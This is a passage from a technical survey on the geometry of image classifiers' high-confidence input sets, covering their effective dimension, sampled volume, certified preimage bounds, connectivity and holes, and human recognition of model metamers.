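Fort and colleagues found an effective dimension above 3,000 for every class in a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 to over 90% test accuracy. Two ResNets trained from different random weights gave similar values of d*. The class manifolds of a small convolutional network and a vision transformer also had very high dimensions.

The training photographs vary in far fewer directions. For a single CIFAR-10 class, about 98 directions account for 90% of the variation between images, and the squared Gaussian width of the images is about 4.5. The network's confident region therefore extends far beyond the photographs in almost every direction. But the figure for a ten-class linear classifier is at least 3,063, so a figure above 3,000 does not by itself show anything special about deep networks, and the differences between networks are more informative.

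| Change | Networks tested | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| More training images, from 250 to 50,000, then augmented images as well | ResNets with 100% training accuracy | Rises |
| Wider layers | WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 | Rises |
| Randomly shuffled training labels | ResNet20 with 100% training accuracy | Falls |
| Averaging the probabilities of more networks | ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 | Falls |
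| Longer training | ResNet20 and a small convolutional network | Falls early, then rises |

On the effect of width, one sentence in the paper's appendix states the opposite, but the measurements there agree with the main text.

With only 250 training images, the effective dimension was far below 3,072. Fort and colleagues suggest that more images let the network join separate regions, which would make the set wider. The slice method cannot test this, because it gives the same kind of result whether the set is connected or in several pieces.

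They also compared effective dimension with robustness in WideResNets of 11 widths, each trained from 15 random starts. Networks with a higher dimension lost less accuracy when the researchers added random noise to the test images. These networks also did better on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of test images with 15 kinds of corruption. The noise comparison covered only two classes because it took so much computation.

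Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks, are an exception to this pattern because they are more accurate than single networks but have a lower effective dimension. For small ensembles, d* grows roughly in proportion to the number of networks. Fort and colleagues explain this by treating the ensemble's region as the overlap of the individual networks' regions. If those regions are placed independently, the number of dimensions the overlap lacks is the sum of the numbers that the individual regions lack.

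At a threshold of 50%, the overlap is only an approximation, because the average confidence can exceed 50% while one network's confidence is much lower. The approximation is nearly exact for class-optimal sets, because if two networks have an average confidence of at least 0.999, each must have at least 0.998.

### Correlation and cause

These experiments do not show that a high effective dimension makes a network accurate or robust. When there are more than two classes, the set at 50% confidence depends on the scale of the logits, so networks with the same accuracy can differ in effective dimension. A fairer comparison would first adjust each network's logit scale, for example so that all the networks have the same average confidence on test photographs.

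In the robustness experiment, layer width could explain the correlation between effective dimension and robustness, because wider networks have a higher effective dimension and might be more robust for other reasons. Comparing networks of equal width would show whether the correlation remains.

Random labels may also require larger slices because the search is harder. To memorise arbitrary labels, a network has to separate many similar images, so its output may vary more abruptly, which would make a gradient search harder even if the sets were equally wide. Running many more searches from different points in each slice could separate this effect from a difference in width. If d* stayed the same, search difficulty would be a less likely explanation.

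Training on more images and shuffling the labels are deliberate changes, so they show that the training data affect the measured dimension. It is unclear how much of this effect comes from the size of the set, the logit scale or the ease of searching.

### Why a high dimension can go with a tiny volume

In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. A patch on the sphere can therefore extend almost 90 degrees from its centre and still contain only a tiny share of all directions.

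Seen from x₀, a ball with an effective dimension of 3,052 out of 3,072 has an angular radius of about 85 degrees, yet it covers only about four in a million directions. For a ball with an effective dimension of 3,002, the share is of the order of 10⁻¹⁷. A search in a 70-dimensional slice could easily find this second ball, but someone drawing random directions would almost certainly never hit it.

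A patch that covers even 1% of all directions must have an effective dimension within about six of D, so a large share implies a high dimension. The converse is not true, so researchers have to estimate separately what share of valid images belongs to a set.

### Sampling outputs over all possible images

A simple way to estimate the set's volume is to draw random images and count how many belong to it. This works if one image in a thousand is in the set, but not if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ is, because the sample will contain none of them.

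Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, adapted a method from physics for such cases. Physicists use the Wang–Landau algorithm to count how many arrangements of a system's particles have each energy. Liu and colleagues replace the arrangement with an image and the energy with the network's output. They used classifiers with two classes and one logit, which is positive if the network favours the digit 1 and negative if it favours 0. They divide the possible logits into bins and estimate S, the logarithm of the number of images in each bin, up to a constant. The algorithm is as follows:

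1. Set S to zero for every bin, set up a second list H that counts visits, and start from a test image.
2. Propose a change to the image and find the logit bin of the result.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, exp(S_old − S_new) × c), where c corrects for proposals that are more likely in one direction than in the other.
4. Add a fixed amount to S for the bin of the current image, and one to its count in H.
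5. When all bins have had roughly equal numbers of visits, halve the amount added to S, reset H and continue from step 2.

Visiting a bin raises its S, which makes the algorithm less likely to accept a return to that bin. The walk therefore spreads over all output values, including those that very few images produce. Suppose one bin contains a million images and another contains ten. Random proposals very rarely lead from the large bin to the small one. But once S is accurate, the algorithm accepts a move back with a probability of only 1 in 100,000, so the walk spends equal time in both bins. The difference in S then gives the ratio of their sizes.

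The original algorithm changes random pixels, which almost never turns noise into an image with a very different logit. Liu and colleagues instead use the gradient to choose changes likely to produce less common outputs. On their digit classifier, the original algorithm explored only logits from about −55 to −53 in 60 million steps, which took around ten days. The gradient version reached positive logits in its first round.

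To check the method, they trained a network on black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels. There are only 2²⁵ such images, or about 34 million, so they could run the network on every one. The estimated histogram matched the true one almost exactly.

They then trained a small convolutional network on full-size MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, and it reached a test accuracy of 97.8%. Most possible images had a logit near −55, which gives a loss of about 10⁻²⁴ for the digit 0, far below any δ in use. The class-optimal set for 0 therefore fills almost the whole space of valid images. The set for 1, which requires a logit of at least 6.91 at δ = 0.001, occupies a vanishingly small part of that space. Genuine test digits had logits between −20 and 12, which are extremely rare among all possible images.

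Liu and colleagues conjecture that noise gets the label 0 because it is slightly closer to pictures of 0 than to pictures of 1. They measured average distances of 0.312 and 0.324. They also looked at 200 samples from each range of five logits in the histogram and found no recognisable digits. As the logit rose, more samples had a black background, so the network may rely on the background to tell the digits apart.

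The exact sizes in the histogram cannot all be right. Liu and colleagues report that images with a logit of 18 are e⁵⁵⁰⁰ times rarer than those with a logit near −55. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so only 256⁷⁸⁴ images exist, or about e⁴³⁴⁷, and no nonempty bin can be e⁵⁵⁰⁰ times smaller than another. The estimate had probably not converged at the positive end. The finding that most images have logits near −55 does not depend on that part of the estimate, because ordinary random sampling can confirm it.

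The results for a larger network, ResNet-18, are even less certain. The sampler reached logits down to about −220, and the histogram dropped suddenly near −33. The sampler had not finished converging, so the researchers drew no conclusions about the relative sizes. They also have no proof that the algorithm converges with gradient proposals, and they say that ImageNet-sized images need faster samplers.

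The histogram also affects what a typical member looks like. If the number of images falls by a factor of e¹⁰ for each unit of logit above the threshold, over 99.99% of the members lie within one unit of that threshold. The set's average appearance then depends almost entirely on images that barely meet the threshold.

*Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this weighting. People rate samples from each bin by how well they fit the intended class, and the method weights each bin's average rating by the number of inputs in that bin. This gives the share of all inputs above a confidence threshold that people would also accept. The published experiments use language models, but the same calculation could apply to a class-optimal set of images if the histogram were accurate.

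### Certified inner and outer bounds

Sampling gives estimates, while other methods prove that particular regions lie inside or outside the set. These methods compute bounds on a preimage, the set of all inputs whose outputs meet a stated condition. An inner bound is a region that lies entirely within the preimage, and an outer bound is a region that contains all of it.

According to *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), computing the exact preimage takes time exponential in the number of neurons, so researchers settle for bounds. For a ReLU network, they can obtain these as follows:

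1. Choose a box of inputs and compute limits on the value that enters each ReLU unit.
2. If a unit is always on or always off within the box, use its exact formula. Otherwise, enclose its output between two straight lines.
3. Combine these lines into a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on the network's output.
4. Use the two bounds to find inputs that certainly meet the condition and inputs that certainly do not.
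5. Split the box into a part where an undecided unit is on and a part where it is off, and repeat for each part.

A network with one input, adapted from an example in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023), shows the effect of a split. Its output is

y = max(0, x) + max(0, x + 1)

with x between −2 and 2, and the condition is y ≤ 1.02. The true preimage runs from −2 to 0.01. The straight lines above the two units are (x + 2)/2 and 3(x + 2)/4, so y is at most 1.25(x + 2). This upper bound is no more than 1.02 when x is at most −1.18, which certifies only 41% of the preimage. Now split at x = 0. For negative x, the first unit is off and the line above the second becomes (x + 2)/2, which is always below 1.02. For positive x, both units are on, so y = 2x + 1 exactly. Together the two parts certify the entire preimage.

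INVPROP, Kotha and colleagues' method in that paper, also works backwards from the output condition. In the example, the input alone limits the value entering the first unit to between −2 and 2. The second unit's output is never negative, so the output condition keeps the first unit's output, and therefore x, at or below 1.02. Taking into account that the second unit always receives x + 1 lowers this limit to 0.01. INVPROP computes only outer bounds.

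*PREMAP* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computes both kinds. One example is a network with two hidden layers of ten units that assigns points on a square to one of four parking lots. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduces an improved version, PREMAP2, with better rules for choosing which unit to split, tighter limits after each split and additional sampling.

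They tested it on classifiers of 32 by 32 pixel images. One had three fully connected layers of 300 units, and the other had three convolutional layers followed by one fully connected layer. They let only a rectangular patch of each image vary, between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels, and allowed any colours inside it, so at most 108 of the 3,072 values could change. The table gives the share of traffic sign tests in which each method took no more than ten minutes to find an inner bound covering about 90% of the preimage. ProbSpec, another recent method, splits the input box instead of the units.

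| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| PREMAP2 | 85% | 70% |
| PREMAP | 50% | 36% |
| ProbSpec | 29% | 13% |

Many of these tests were easy because most patches do not change the label, so the preimage fills nearly the whole box. Convolutional networks are harder because they have many more units to split, with 28,800 in the first layer alone. Patches near the centre of a traffic sign were also harder than patches near the edge.

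The certificate covers which inputs lie in a region but not the region's volume. Björklund and colleagues estimate the volume by sampling, and with 2,000 samples most of their 90% confidence intervals were less than one percentage point wide. Their estimates are accurate because the preimages in these tests fill a large part of a small box. Sampling would run into the same problem as before if the set occupied one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the space.

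The patch tests also concern the predicted label, whereas a class-optimal set requires near-certainty. PREMAP requires conditions that are linear in the logits, and near-certainty is not, but it can be bracketed by two conditions that are. With ten classes and δ = 0.001, an input certainly belongs to the set if the logit of its class exceeds every other logit by at least 9.10, and it can belong only if every margin is at least 6.91. The class-optimal set would therefore lie between an inner bound for the first condition and an outer bound for the second.

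Computing such bounds for whole photographs is still far from feasible. GoogLeNet's usual input has 150,528 values, over a thousand times as many as the largest patch. Faster computers alone are unlikely to close this gap, because computing the bounds is a #P-hard counting problem, and nobody knows an efficient method for such problems. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) therefore offers statistical guarantees that hold with high probability rather than certainty. Its method, RF-ProVe, uses randomised decision trees to propose regions that seem to meet the condition, then refines them by drawing more samples. The guarantees concern how pure the regions are and how much of the preimage they cover.

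## Whether the set is connected and free of holes

A set can have a high effective dimension and still consist of many separate pieces. The paths described earlier join particular pairs of inputs, so they don't show that the set is path-connected, which would require a path within the set between every pair.

A path-connected set can still have a hole. A metal washer is in one piece, but a loop around its hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the metal. A path-connected set is simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the set. Equivalently, every loop must be the edge of a disc, possibly stretched or crumpled, that lies entirely inside the set.

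Whether the set is connected and whether it has holes can both depend on the loss threshold δ. Suppose one of two classes leads the other by s = 2 + ‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the distance of the input x from zero. The lead is always positive, so the class's decision region is the whole space, which is connected and has no holes. At δ = 0.001, the lead must be at least 6.91, which excludes a ball of radius 2.2 around zero. If the input has one pixel value, this ball is a line segment, and removing it splits the line in two. With two pixel values, the ball is a disc, and a loop around it cannot shrink to a point within the set. With three or more, any loop can slip past the ball and shrink to a point, so the set is simply connected even though it surrounds a gap.

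Even in a space with many dimensions, some loops may not shrink to a point. If the lead is 2 + x² + y², where x and y are two pixel values and the others have no effect, the threshold removes a tube that runs through the whole space. A loop around the tube cannot shrink to a point without crossing it, however many other dimensions there are.

### Networks that never widen

Quynh Nguyen, Mahesh Chandra Mukkamala and Matthias Hein proved in 2018 that certain networks have only connected decision regions. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, restate the theorem for fully connected networks. It has three conditions:

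- No layer has more units than the one before it, and the first has no more units than there are input values.
- Every weight matrix has full rank. Together with the first condition, this means that the linear step in each layer can produce every possible list of outputs.
- The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value.

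Leaky ReLU meets the third condition. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant such as 0.01. Ordinary ReLU fails the condition because it is flat for negative inputs and never returns a negative number.

The proof works backwards from the output, taking the preimage of a set under each step of the network:

1. Start with all lists of logits in which class k has the highest score. Linear inequalities define this set, so it is convex and therefore connected.
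2. Take its preimage under the last linear step. This is a copy of the set, extended without end along any directions that the step ignores, so it is still connected.
3. Take the preimage of the result under the activation function. A continuous function can undo the activation, so this step bends and stretches the set without tearing it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier layer until the input is reached.

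The same argument rules out holes, because a convex set has none and neither extending a set in this way nor bending it creates one. These decision regions are therefore simply connected too. The argument works for any loss threshold δ, because the lists of logits with a loss of at most δ form a convex set. In a network that meets the three conditions, every class-optimal set is therefore non-empty, in one piece and free of holes, however small δ is.

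Beise and Dias Da Cruz (2020), in *Topological properties of basins of attraction*, show how to relax the third condition. They study autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input, but their treatment of the activation function also applies here. Given a path between two points in the set of activation outputs, we can cut it into short pieces, choose an activation input that produces each cut point, and join these inputs by straight lines. Each coordinate of the input only rises or only falls along a line, so if the activation never decreases, its output stays between the outputs at the two ends, close to the original path. The activation can thus be flat in places, provided it still takes every real value, which ReLU does not.

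### Why common classifiers fall outside the theorem

A network that meets every condition except the one on width can have a disconnected decision region. One example has a single input x and two hidden units that apply a leaky ReLU, σ, with a slope of 0.1 for negative numbers. Its output is σ(x) + σ(−x) = 0.9|x|. If the network assigns a class whenever this output exceeds 0.9, that class's decision region consists of two separate pieces, x < −1 and x > 1.

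In common convolutional networks, the first layer is wider than the input. One small CIFAR-100 classifier, for example, turns 3,072 input values into 65,536 (64 channels of 32 by 32). It also uses ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. The theorem therefore does not apply to such networks, and their regions may or may not be connected.

For narrow networks, Beise and colleagues prove a weaker result that includes ReLU. If no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of every decision region is unbounded. This is because a bounded region in D dimensions needs at least D + 1 flat sides, as a triangle in the plane needs three, and a narrow network cannot produce that many. A region may still have several pieces, but any piece that contains a valid image also contains one with at least one pixel value at its limit.

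For two classes, this holds at every loss threshold. Requiring a lead of 6.91 has the same effect as lowering a constant in the last layer by 6.91, which gives another network of the same width.

To test the width limit, Beise and colleagues trained ReLU networks to separate points on a sphere from points on a larger sphere around it. A network that does this perfectly must give the inner sphere a bounded region. They used inputs with 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions and trained 100 networks for each combination of dimension, depth and width. Networks whose layers were only as wide as the input never classified every test point correctly. Some networks with one more unit per layer did, but in several of these wider settings all 100 networks failed.

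The limit had no visible effect on real images. Networks much narrower than the input still classified every training image correctly on MNIST, on pictures of clothing and on handwritten letters. Fitting these datasets does not seem to require any class to have an isolated region.

Beise and Dias Da Cruz add that, on any bounded region, a narrow network with a single output reaches its highest and lowest values on the boundary. A narrow two-class network therefore cannot produce a lead like 2 + ‖x‖², which is lowest at the origin, and its class-optimal set cannot surround a ball-shaped gap. The set can still surround a tube-shaped gap. With three inputs x, y and z, three ReLU units can respond to directions 120 degrees apart in the x–y plane. Their sum is zero along the z-axis and grows in every direction away from it, so the inputs where the sum is above a threshold surround a tube.

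### Connected only through invalid images

These theorems treat every real number as a possible pixel value, so the paths they guarantee may leave the valid range. Beise and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x and y, between −1 and 1. In and near this box, the network's output simplifies to

s = (x + y)/2 + 0.75 − 2 max(0, y − x − 1)

and one class wins wherever s is negative. The corners (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) both belong to this class, with s = −0.25 and s = −1.25. Any path between them has to cross the line y = x + 1. On that line s equals x + 1.25, which is negative only for x below −1.25, outside the box. The two corners are therefore connected through invalid inputs but lie in separate pieces of the region inside the box.

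Replacing ReLU with a leaky ReLU of slope 0.01 gives the same result, and this network meets all three conditions of the 2018 theorem. A network with provably connected decision regions can therefore still have a region that is disconnected when restricted to valid images.

### The percolation conjecture

Vrabel and colleagues suggest that connectivity comes mostly from the number of dimensions and appears before any training. They base this on percolation theory. In its simplest model, each cell of a large grid is open with probability p, independently of the others. When p is small, the open cells form small clusters. Above a critical value of p, a single cluster spreads across the whole grid. This value is about 0.59 for a two-dimensional square grid, and it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions because each cell has two neighbours per dimension.

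For a network with one output between 0 and 1, the argument goes as follows:

1. Cover the output range with overlapping intervals of length δ: from 0 to δ, from δ/2 to 3δ/2, and so on.
2. Divide the input space into cubes so small that all outputs within one cube fit into one interval. This is possible because the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.
3. Label each cube with its interval, or with both if two intervals fit.
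4. Look for a chain of neighbouring cubes with the same label. Along any path through such a chain, the output varies by at most δ.

If the labels were independent and each had a probability p of about δ, this would be ordinary percolation. Vrabel and colleagues estimate that a cube would then lie outside the large cluster for its label with probability roughly exp(−pD). With p = 0.001, this is about 5% for a CIFAR-10 image and less than 10⁻⁶⁵ for an ImageNet image. They conjecture that in a randomly initialised network, two random inputs with nearly equal outputs almost always have such a path between them as D grows.

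The claim remains a conjecture because the argument for it assumes that the cubes' labels are independent, and they are not. Neighbouring cubes have more similar outputs as the cubes get smaller. Vrabel and colleagues expect this similarity to make connections more likely, so that assuming independence underestimates connectivity.

But similarity between neighbours does not guarantee that the set is connected. Suppose the lead is 2 + x², where x is the value of one pixel and the other pixels have no effect. Almost all neighbouring cubes agree, but in any number of dimensions the inputs with a lead of at least 6.91 form two separate pieces, one with x above 2.2 and one with x below −2.2. Randomly initialised networks are unlikely to compute such a function, but a proof that the set is connected would have to use some property that rules it out.

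The conjecture may also not cover near-certain outputs. It requires each label to have a probability of at least order δ, except for a group of labels whose total probability is small. Vrabel and colleagues had to search for inputs that give an untrained network near-zero loss, which suggests that random inputs seldom do. The class-optimal set may therefore correspond to one of the exempt labels. If that label's probability is far below 1/D, the percolation argument gives no reason to expect one large cluster.

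### A path in an untrained network

Vrabel and colleagues also looked for a path in a randomly initialised ResNet18 with inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images. An untrained network hasn't learned to classify any photographs, so they found both endpoints by searching from weak noise. They penalised fine detail in only one endpoint to make the two differ.

The straight line between the endpoints had a loss barrier. Optimising the point with the highest loss left a smaller barrier on each side of it. Repeating the step on both halves gave a path of four straight segments, along which the loss stayed below 0.001.

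This path shows that near-zero loss can extend between two quite different inputs in an untrained network. It is weaker evidence for the conjecture, which concerns random inputs and a trend as D grows. Vrabel and colleagues show such a path for only one pair, and they could not test larger inputs because their search in GoogLeNet failed to find endpoints.

They also followed straight lines between synthetic inputs during training, using five pairs per class and a looser loss threshold of 0.005. The average barrier fell during the first batches and epochs, then levelled off while the variation between pairs grew. They suggest that training favours functions that do not change unnecessarily between similar inputs. This might explain why paths in trained networks are nearly straight, but they describe the idea as speculation.

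### Filling a loop with a surface

Arjhun Swaminathan and Mete Akgün of the University of Tübingen tested loops directly in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026). They believe it is the first such test on deep image classifiers. Their program tries to build a surface that spans a given loop while every image on it keeps the same label:

1. Choose four images with the same predicted label and join them in a ring, using Fawzi and colleagues' midpoint method for each side. These four sides stay fixed.
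2. Span the ring with a patch that blends the four images x₁ to x₄: (1 − u)(1 − v)x₁ + u(1 − v)x₂ + uv x₃ + (1 − u)v x₄, with u and v between 0 and 1.
3. Run the network on a grid of images from the patch. If all have the right label, accept the patch.
4. Otherwise, split it into four smaller patches, with new corners at the midpoints of its sides and at its centre. Corners on the edge of the surface come from the fixed paths.
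5. If a new corner inside the surface has the wrong label, move it in small steps until the label is right. Then move it back as far as the label allows.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every patch that fails, for up to 14 rounds of splitting.

The program also accepts a patch without checking its interior if all four corners have the right label and lie close together, within a root-mean-square difference of half a brightness level out of 255. If any patch still fails both tests after 14 rounds, the loop counts as unresolved.

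For ImageNet, Swaminathan and Akgün tested one loop for each of the 1,000 classes in six pretrained networks. They usually took the first four validation photographs that the network assigned to the class. The program filled all 6,000 loops and never needed more than 10 rounds of splitting. In 37 cases, it first stopped because a photograph's label had changed when the image was saved and reloaded, and the researchers replaced that photograph.

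| Network | Loops filled without splitting | Mean number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| Swin-T | 41.5% | 4,462 |

The three newer networks, at the bottom of the table, needed far fewer patches. Each network had its own photographs, so the difference may not come from the architecture. The number of patches also depends on how the photographs are joined into a loop. In about one class in five, joining the same four photographs in a different order changed whether the first patch passed without splitting. The number of patches is therefore a poor measure of how complicated a region is.

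### Trained and untrained networks

To compare trained and untrained networks, Swaminathan and Akgün used a small convolutional classifier for CIFAR-100. They trained it from two random starts, reaching 68% test accuracy each time, and tested ten loops in each class.

One of the untrained versions gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so for both untrained versions the researchers subtracted each class's average logit over the test images before choosing the class with the highest score. After this adjustment, 77 classes in one version and 75 in the other had enough images to form loops.

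| Network | Loops tested | Loops filled | Median number of patches | Right labels in the first patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, first start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7,960 | 84% |
| Trained, second start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,482 | 81% |
| Untrained, first start | 770 | 394 | 64,564 | 6% |
| Untrained, second start | 750 | 483 | 60,690 | 7% |

In total, the program filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in the untrained ones. It ran out of rounds on the other 643. A program with more rounds or a better way of moving the corners might fill them, so these failures do not show that the loops surround holes. They also do not count against path-connectedness, because the program had already built all four sides of each loop.

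The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because subtracting the average logits changes the decision regions and because the trained and untrained networks assign different images to a class. The number of patches also showed no steady trend during training. In one network, the median was 25,942 after one epoch (one pass through the training images), 6,483 after three, 15,105 after ten and 15,987 after thirty.

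### A region with a known hole

The program's success in filling loops is informative only if it fails when no filling exists, so Swaminathan and Akgün ran it on an artificial region with a tube removed. Two of the 3,072 input values had to lie in a ring around the tube, and the others could take any value.

The program failed to fill a loop around a tube with a radius of 12 brightness levels. After 14 rounds, 14,732 patches still met neither test. A loop that did not go around the tube needed only one patch. The original success flag was positive in both cases because it recorded only that the program had returned a surface, so the researchers adopted the stricter rule about unresolved patches.

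They then made the tube narrower. The program left the loop unresolved at radii of 4, 1 and 0.5 brightness levels. At 0.25 and below, it accepted a surface that ran straight across the tube. In this region, it detected tubes whose radius was at least the size limit for unchecked patches, and missed those whose radius was half that limit or less.

### Resolution, anchors and pixel range

Labels in real networks can change over distances much shorter than the size limit. In three surfaces that Swaminathan and Akgün examined in detail, every new corner ended up less than a tenth of that limit, or about 0.05 brightness levels, from its original position. They also checked two finished surfaces at 4,225 points each and found no wrong labels on one and six on the other, all inside patches that the program had accepted for their size alone. A finer surface might avoid those spots, or the spots might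 belong to a narrow tube that no surface could avoid.

The researchers also tried other size limits. Reducing the limit from one brightness level to an eighth of a level multiplied the average number of patches by 36 in the 112 cases where the program succeeded at every limit. Across the three limits other than the usual half level, 13 of 588 attempts failed because the program could not restore a corner's label. These failures are not evidence of holes, but the perfect record applies only to the half-level limit.

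As with paths, filling may be easy partly because standard networks are so sensitive to faint patterns. Adversarially trained networks are less sensitive, so they would be a harder test, but none of the six ImageNet networks was trained this way.

The choice of anchors, the four images at the corners, also limits the result. The 6,000 ImageNet loops are one loop per class in each network, and all of them run between photographs along nearly straight sides. A region could have a tube-shaped hole that none of these loops surrounds. Loops between unrecognisable textures, or between a photograph and an adversarial example, would test other parts of the region. Even a proof that every loop shrinks to a point would not rule out ball-shaped holes, since a loop can slip off a ball.

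The program does not limit pixel values. This may matter less here than in the theorems, because a blend of valid images is always valid and only the corrections can push values out of range. But a corrected image lies very close to the decision boundary, so bringing it back into range or rounding it to whole brightness levels could change its label. Only the four anchors had to keep their label after being saved and reloaded.

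The experiment also does not test the class-optimal set, because it uses only labels. The corrected corners are so close to the decision boundary that they lie far outside the set at δ = 0.001, so a surface can keep the right label everywhere and still cross large areas where the network's confidence is low. To test loops in the class-optimal set, the program would have to start from edges with a loss of at most δ, check the loss at every grid point, and lower it below δ at each corner that fails, as Vrabel and colleagues do for the worst point on a path.

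## How people and other networks judge the same inputs

An input belongs to the class-optimal set if the network's loss for that class is at most δ, whether a person sees an object of that class in it, a different object or nothing at all. High accuracy on photographs does not show that people and the network agree on other inputs, because photographs fill such a small part of the input space. Researchers therefore have to measure agreement with people separately. They usually ask people to choose from a fixed list of answers, and the answers on the list can change the result a great deal.

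### Matching the activations of a photograph

In vision research, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to people. For example, human colour vision relies on three types of sensor, so two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look identical if each type responds equally to both. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to artificial networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is a synthetic input that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural image. Feather, Durango, Gonzalez and McDermott had presented the method in a 2019 conference paper. *MAME* (2025) lists both studies among attempts to measure how well networks align with human vision.

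To make a metamer of a photograph, the program does the following:

1. Run the network on the photograph and record the activations A of the chosen layer.
2. Start a new image from weak random noise around mid-grey, and record its activations A′ in the same layer.
3. Compute the mismatch ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.
4. Change the pixels by gradient steps to reduce the mismatch, for 24,000 steps. A step can have a length of at most 1 at first, and this limit halves every 3,000 steps.
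5. Keep the result only if it matches the photograph much better than random pairs of training images match each other, and if the network gives both the same label.

Feather and colleagues left out smoothness penalties and other priors on purpose, because these would hide the differences the test is meant to reveal.

A layer can discard information that later layers cannot recover. If a layer's only unit computes x − y, the inputs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.7) both give 0.2, and every later layer computes the same values for both. An exact metamer at one layer is therefore also a metamer at every later layer, including the logits. If the photograph belongs to a class-optimal set, every exact metamer of it has the same loss and so belongs to the set too. In practice, metamers match only approximately. Feather and colleagues checked the label but not the loss, so some of their images may fall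 outside the set at δ = 0.001.

### Recognition falls with depth

The main experiments took place online. Participants saw a picture for 300 milliseconds and a noise pattern for another 300, then chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "keyboard". The pictures came from 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 per category. Each participant saw each photograph only once, either in its original form or as a metamer from one layer. Across the 12 experiments, 270 participants remained after attention checks.

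In the 2019 laboratory version of the task, people classified 88.8% of natural photographs correctly, and the online participants did about as well or better. They also recognised metamers from early layers, which look almost like the original photographs. Recognition fell with layer depth and was close to 6.25%, the rate expected from guessing, at the last layers. The networks still recognised these last-layer images as well as the photographs. Many of the images look like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, so participants seem to have been guessing rather than consistently seeing some other object.

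This held for all ten standard networks in the comparison, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger datasets. Feather and colleagues also tested several possible explanations:

- Four networks trained without class labels, by learning to give similar outputs for different crops of one image, showed the same decline.
- Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers more recognisable.
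- Two networks that recognise spoken words had the same problem. People could rarely identify the word in late-layer metamers, which sound like noise.

As with other searches, the results do not show what share of all metamers people would fail to recognise, but they do show that unrecognisable ones are easy to reach from noise. Success on the test would prove less than failure does, because a network that output its input unchanged would have perfectly recognisable metamers without recognising anything.

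### What adversarial training changes

People recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained image networks in the first comparison better than those from standard networks, though they still recognised late-layer metamers less well than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not have this effect. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search for a standard AlexNet's metamers made them somewhat more recognisable, but less so than adversarial training did.

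Robustness to attacks does not seem to directly make a network's metamers more recognisable. Across 26 image networks, robustness and the recognisability of final-layer metamers had a correlation of 0.73, but this came mostly from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but one had much more recognisable metamers, mainly in its middle layers. That version reduces the distortion that arises when a network lowers an image's resolution, while the other begins with filters modelled on the visual cortex.

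### Whether other networks recognise them

Feather and colleagues also gave each network's metamers to the other networks. The 28 other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Other networks recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often. Across 219 layers from many image networks, the rate at which other networks recognised a layer's metamers was closely correlated with the rate at which people did.

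Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the mismatch with people comes from invariances specific to one network, meaning changes to the input that leave that network's activations the same. Any two networks trained on photographs have to ignore many of the same differences, such as changes in lighting, but each may also ignore differences that change the other's activations.

People might have such personal invariances too, in which case the mismatch would not be a difference between people and networks. Testing this directly would require making metamers for an individual brain, which nobody can currently do. Feather and colleagues argue against the idea because changes to training and architecture reduced these invariances considerably, so a recognition system does not need them. That shows the invariances are avoidable in networks, but people could still have them.

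### Replacing the content while keeping the logits

Metamers start from noise and may end up looking like anything. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, instead give an image the content of a chosen photograph while holding the logits fixed. They built an invertible network, which turns the D pixel values into D output numbers without losing any information. The first C outputs are the logits, z_s. The other outputs, z_n, play no part in the classification. Because every list of D outputs belongs to exactly one image, the outputs of two photographs can be recombined:

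1. Run the network on photograph A and keep its logits.
2. Run it on photograph B and keep all the other outputs.
3. Join the two lists and run the network backwards to get an image.

The resulting image looks like B but has exactly the logits of A. If A is in a class-optimal set, the new image is too, with the same loss. The network's accuracy was similar to that of standard ResNets. Its top prediction was wrong for 29.5% of ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50. Jacobsen and colleagues obtained a similar result in an ordinary ResNet-152, using a gradient search that matches the logits approximately. Their evidence that the content has changed is example images, not a recognition experiment.

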